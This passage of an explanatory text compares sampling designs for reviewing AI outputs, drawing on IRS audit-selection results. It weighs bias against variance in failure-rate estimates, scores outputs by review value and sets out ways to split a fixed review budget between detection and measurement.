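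*Greedy* selection always audits the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax. *Optimistic* selection adds a bonus for uncertain predictions, so the model learns about unfamiliar returns. Both methods estimate average unpaid tax from the model's predictions for every return. The table gives bias and standard deviation as percentages of the true average.

| Method | Revenue | Bias | Standard deviation |
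|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| 90% greedy, 10% random, model-based estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 90% greedy, 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favoring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
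| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favoring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

All the targeted methods recovered more than three times as much revenue as random audits, and the differences between them were within the experiment's uncertainty. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore removed almost all of the bias with little or no loss of revenue, but its standard deviation was about three times that of greedy selection.

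For a single year's estimate, the biased methods were often closer to the truth. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was 10.5% for the model-based method with 10% random audits and 21.5% for greedy selection, compared with 26.8% and 34.2% for the two versions of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small.

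That argument is stronger for a team that reviews outputs every day, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. If the errors were independent and the biases stayed the same, the more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling would overtake greedy selection after two or three rounds and the model-based method with 10% random audits after about 15.

Both versions of Adaptive Bin Sampling in the table select 80% of their audits greedily, so they are close to a full review of the top stratum with random sampling below. The fairest comparison is with a design that also uses 120 random audits a year but leaves the other 480 out of its estimate. That design recovered $38.7 million with a standard deviation of 29.9%, while the precision-favoring version recovered more with a lower standard deviation. Some of this advantage may come from more tuning, since Henderson and colleagues tried 480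 combinations of settings for Adaptive Bin Sampling and only 8 for the simpler design.

Such a small random portion would work less well for rare failures. About half of the tax audits found something, so 120 random draws were still informative. In the running example, 120 random reviews split between B and C would find no failures about 44% of the time.

The IRS later redesigned its research audits but kept two samples. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency selected 1,500 returns for 2021 with a method that gave every return a chance of selection. It then chose 2,500 of the remaining returns because they seemed likely to have a large tax change. The total was far below the 12,500 or more in earlier years, and IRS officials expected a less certain estimate. They were looking for ways to combine the research audits with ordinary enforcement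 audits. By August 2025 the agency had documented how its selection models worked, but GAO still considered the plans for validating and evaluating them incomplete.

### When a review can change the outcome

A team that only wants to prevent harm still has to decide which outputs to read first. *Risk Is Not Review Value*, published in September 2026, scores each answer by

*r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

where *r* is the risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is its impact and *q* is the cost of the review. An answer with a 90% risk and a *c* of 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with a 50% risk and a *c* of 1 scores 0.5, if impact and cost are equal. A wrong number that the reviewer can copy from a table might therefore deserve attention before a more suspicious answer that nobody knows how to repair.

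The benchmark contained 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Reviewers could check 144. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest possible with 144 reviews. But the review-value ranking selected about 102 wrong answers that were repairable under the benchmark's rules, compared with 43 for the risk ranking. After repairs, 71.6% of the wrong answers remained with the review-value ranking, compared with 88.1% with the risk ranking.

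This result depends heavily on assumed values of *c* and *h*, which the researchers set by hand for each type of error.

| Type of error | Correctability (*c*) | Impact (*h*) | *c* × *h* | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
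| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

A wrong conclusion has three times the assumed impact of a wrong number but a lower priority, because it is harder to correct. The review-value ranking therefore left 67% of the impact unreviewed, compared with 55% under the risk ranking. Raising the two ratings behind each *c* by 0.2 removed the advantage in repairs and left 88.8% of the wrong answers in place. The test is also partly circular, because the type of error determined both its priority and, in most cases, whether the benchmark counted it as repairable. No human reviewer tried to repair the answers in the main test.

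The benchmark gave no credit for blocking an answer or passing it to a specialist. A safety team can often withhold dangerous advice even if nobody can correct it quickly, so the team's values of *c* should account for every action a reviewer could take. If the outputs have already reached users, *c* depends on whether the team can still warn someone or fix the model.

Gulati and Wunder reach a similar conclusion about giving a model extra computing time. They show that the best policy ranks questions by how much the extra time is expected to improve the answers, since a wrong answer may stay wrong after more attempts. In their experiments, selecting questions with a classifier that read the model's internal activity worked better than selecting them at random. It worked better than using the model's own confidence only when that confidence was a weaker guide.

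Review value works for ordering a queue, but it can't replace random sampling. Reviewers in the benchmark saw none of the answers with distorted scope, so they would never have learned how common these errors were or whether they were really that hard to correct.

### Three ways to share the budget

The table compares three practical designs for the Pali translations, each with 3,000 reviews. All random samples below the top 500 use Neyman quotas.

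| Design | Reviews | Major errors found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blended sample | 400 at random from the top 500, 2,600 below | 187 | 0.30 |
| Two separate budgets | The top 500 for detection, 2,500 at random from all strata for measurement | 210 | 0.31 |
| Full review of the top | All of the top 500, 2,500 at random below | 213 | 0.30 |

The results are close because the top stratum is small. If the detection budget grew to 1,500, reviewers would find about 226 errors with two separate budgets (standard error 0.41) and about 229 with full review of the top 1,500 (standard error 0.38). The choice between the designs therefore depends mostly on how the team works.

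*One blended sample* draws at random from every stratum but takes a larger share of the risky ones. It suits a team that can get few reviews, because every verdict helps both to catch failures and to measure them, and one set of weights covers the whole sample. It also works when the riskiest stratum is too large to read in full, as in the running example. Its main weakness is that experts don't read some of the outputs the team already suspects. In the Pali version, the 100 unread translations in the riskiest stratum would contain about 28 major errors.

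Separate budgets for detection and measurement let the detection team change its methods at any time. If an expert finds a dangerous answer about home wiring, the team can immediately search for similar ones. Those extra outputs have no known chance of selection, so they can't be included in the failure-rate estimate, but the separate random sample is unaffected. That sample also shows what share of all failures the detection team catches. Pinterest works this way, and Dobi and colleagues describe its measurement system as complementary to the kinds of systems that platforms use for review and enforcement.

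The disadvantage is that the estimate ignores useful detection reviews. Some outputs also appear in both samples (about 75 in the Pali design), but experts need to read them only once. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, accounts for this overlap by counting a random audit against the review budget only if an analyst wouldn't have reviewed that transaction anyway. In simulations on financial data, too few random audits delayed the evidence needed to automate decisions, while too many eventually added more work than they saved.

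In *full review of the top with random sampling below*, experts review every output in the highest-risk group and a random sample of the rest. Reviews of the top group both catch failures and count toward the failure-rate estimate, and they add no sampling error because they cover the whole group. This method is the best choice when a small group of outputs has a high failure rate and someone can act on each failure. The team must define the group before reading and then review all of it. If experts read down the ranking and stop after 400 of 500, the last 100 have no chance of review and the estimate no longer covers them. Defining the group by rank, such as the 200 highest scores each day, keeps its size predictable when the classifier flags more outputs than usual.

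Whichever design a team chooses, its random reviews shouldn't depend too heavily on where earlier failures occurred. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested this with invented records in which the pattern of errors changed but the visible information did not. With about 100 audits, sampling guided by past errors had a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% for uniform sampling. The researchers built this case to be difficult, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

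For most teams with about 1,000 reviews, a sensible start is to use a blended sample and set aside a small number of reviews for following leads. In the running example, the team could randomly draw 300 outputs from A, 184 from B and 416 from C. Experts would find about 64 failures in this sample, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Investigators could then use the other 100 reviews to look for similar failures.
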